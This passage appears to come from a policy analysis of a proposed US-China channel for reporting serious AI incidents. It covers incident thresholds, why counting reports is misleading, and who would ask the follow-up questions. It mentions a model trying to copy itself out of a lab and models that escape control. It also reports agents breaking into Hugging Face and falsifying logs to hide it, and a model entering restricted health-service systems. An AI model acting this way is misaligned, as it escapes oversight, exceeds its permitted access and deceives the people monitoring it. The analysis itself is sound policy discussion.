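Wong proposes a more direct link through a committee of officials and experts from both countries. The committee would maintain shared tests for dangerous autonomy and power-seeking, and scientists could use it to report warning signs in particular models. Participating officials would hear the technical answers themselves instead of relying on a scientist's summary.

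### What an incident report would reveal

The incident channel could become a better source of evidence than the dialogue, because a report through it would describe something that had happened. Bessent said either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. The channel's design was still largely unknown in mid-November. According to EconoTimes, public statements didn't specify who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

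American experts have different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan thinks the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would exclude many of the incidents most relevant to misalignment, such as a model's failed attempt to copy itself out of a laboratory, which would cause no such harm.

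Yuyuan Tantian comes closer to that case. It lists models that go out of control or escape as events both sides would need to hear about at once, and wants the two countries to decide which behavior counts as a serious loss of control. It also calls for reporting deadlines and some consequence for governments that don't comply. This is an unusually concrete Chinese account of the danger. It is also convenient for China, because a strict duty to report would probably expose the United States more for now. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American systems. Agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and another OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian health statistics service.

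The number of reports would be a poor measure of caution. For example, one country might have 20 serious incidents in a year, of which its developers detect 16 and its government reports eight. Another might have 40 incidents but poor monitoring, so its developers detect only four and its government reports two. Judged by reports alone, the second country would seem four times as safe, although it had twice as many incidents.

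Silence from Beijing would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that nothing had happened, that no laboratory had noticed an incident, that a company hadn't told the government, or that the government had decided to hide it. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Without such rules, an American official who heard nothing from China wouldn't know whether Chinese officials had heard anything. Even under good rules, a company can't report what it hasn't detected, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

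The contents of incident reports would be more useful than the number of reports. A report could show whether the developer found the problem itself, how long that took, and what it stopped or changed afterward. A government could also check a report against what its own intelligence agencies knew. If Beijing disclosed an incident that Washington didn't know about, that would be better evidence of concern than a report of something already in the newspapers.

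Much would depend on who handled the follow-up questions. Triolo suggests technical staff, perhaps working through existing safety institutions. Unlike a trade official, who could only pass the message on, they could ask how the system got around its safeguards and judge from the answer whether the other side understood what had gone wrong.

A prompt call could also keep a government from mistaking a technical accident for an attack, a danger Christopher LaRoche raises in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, according to EconoTimes. But the call would work only if the government receiving it believed the caller, and that government would have little reason to if neither side had used the channel for anything smaller before the first serious incident.
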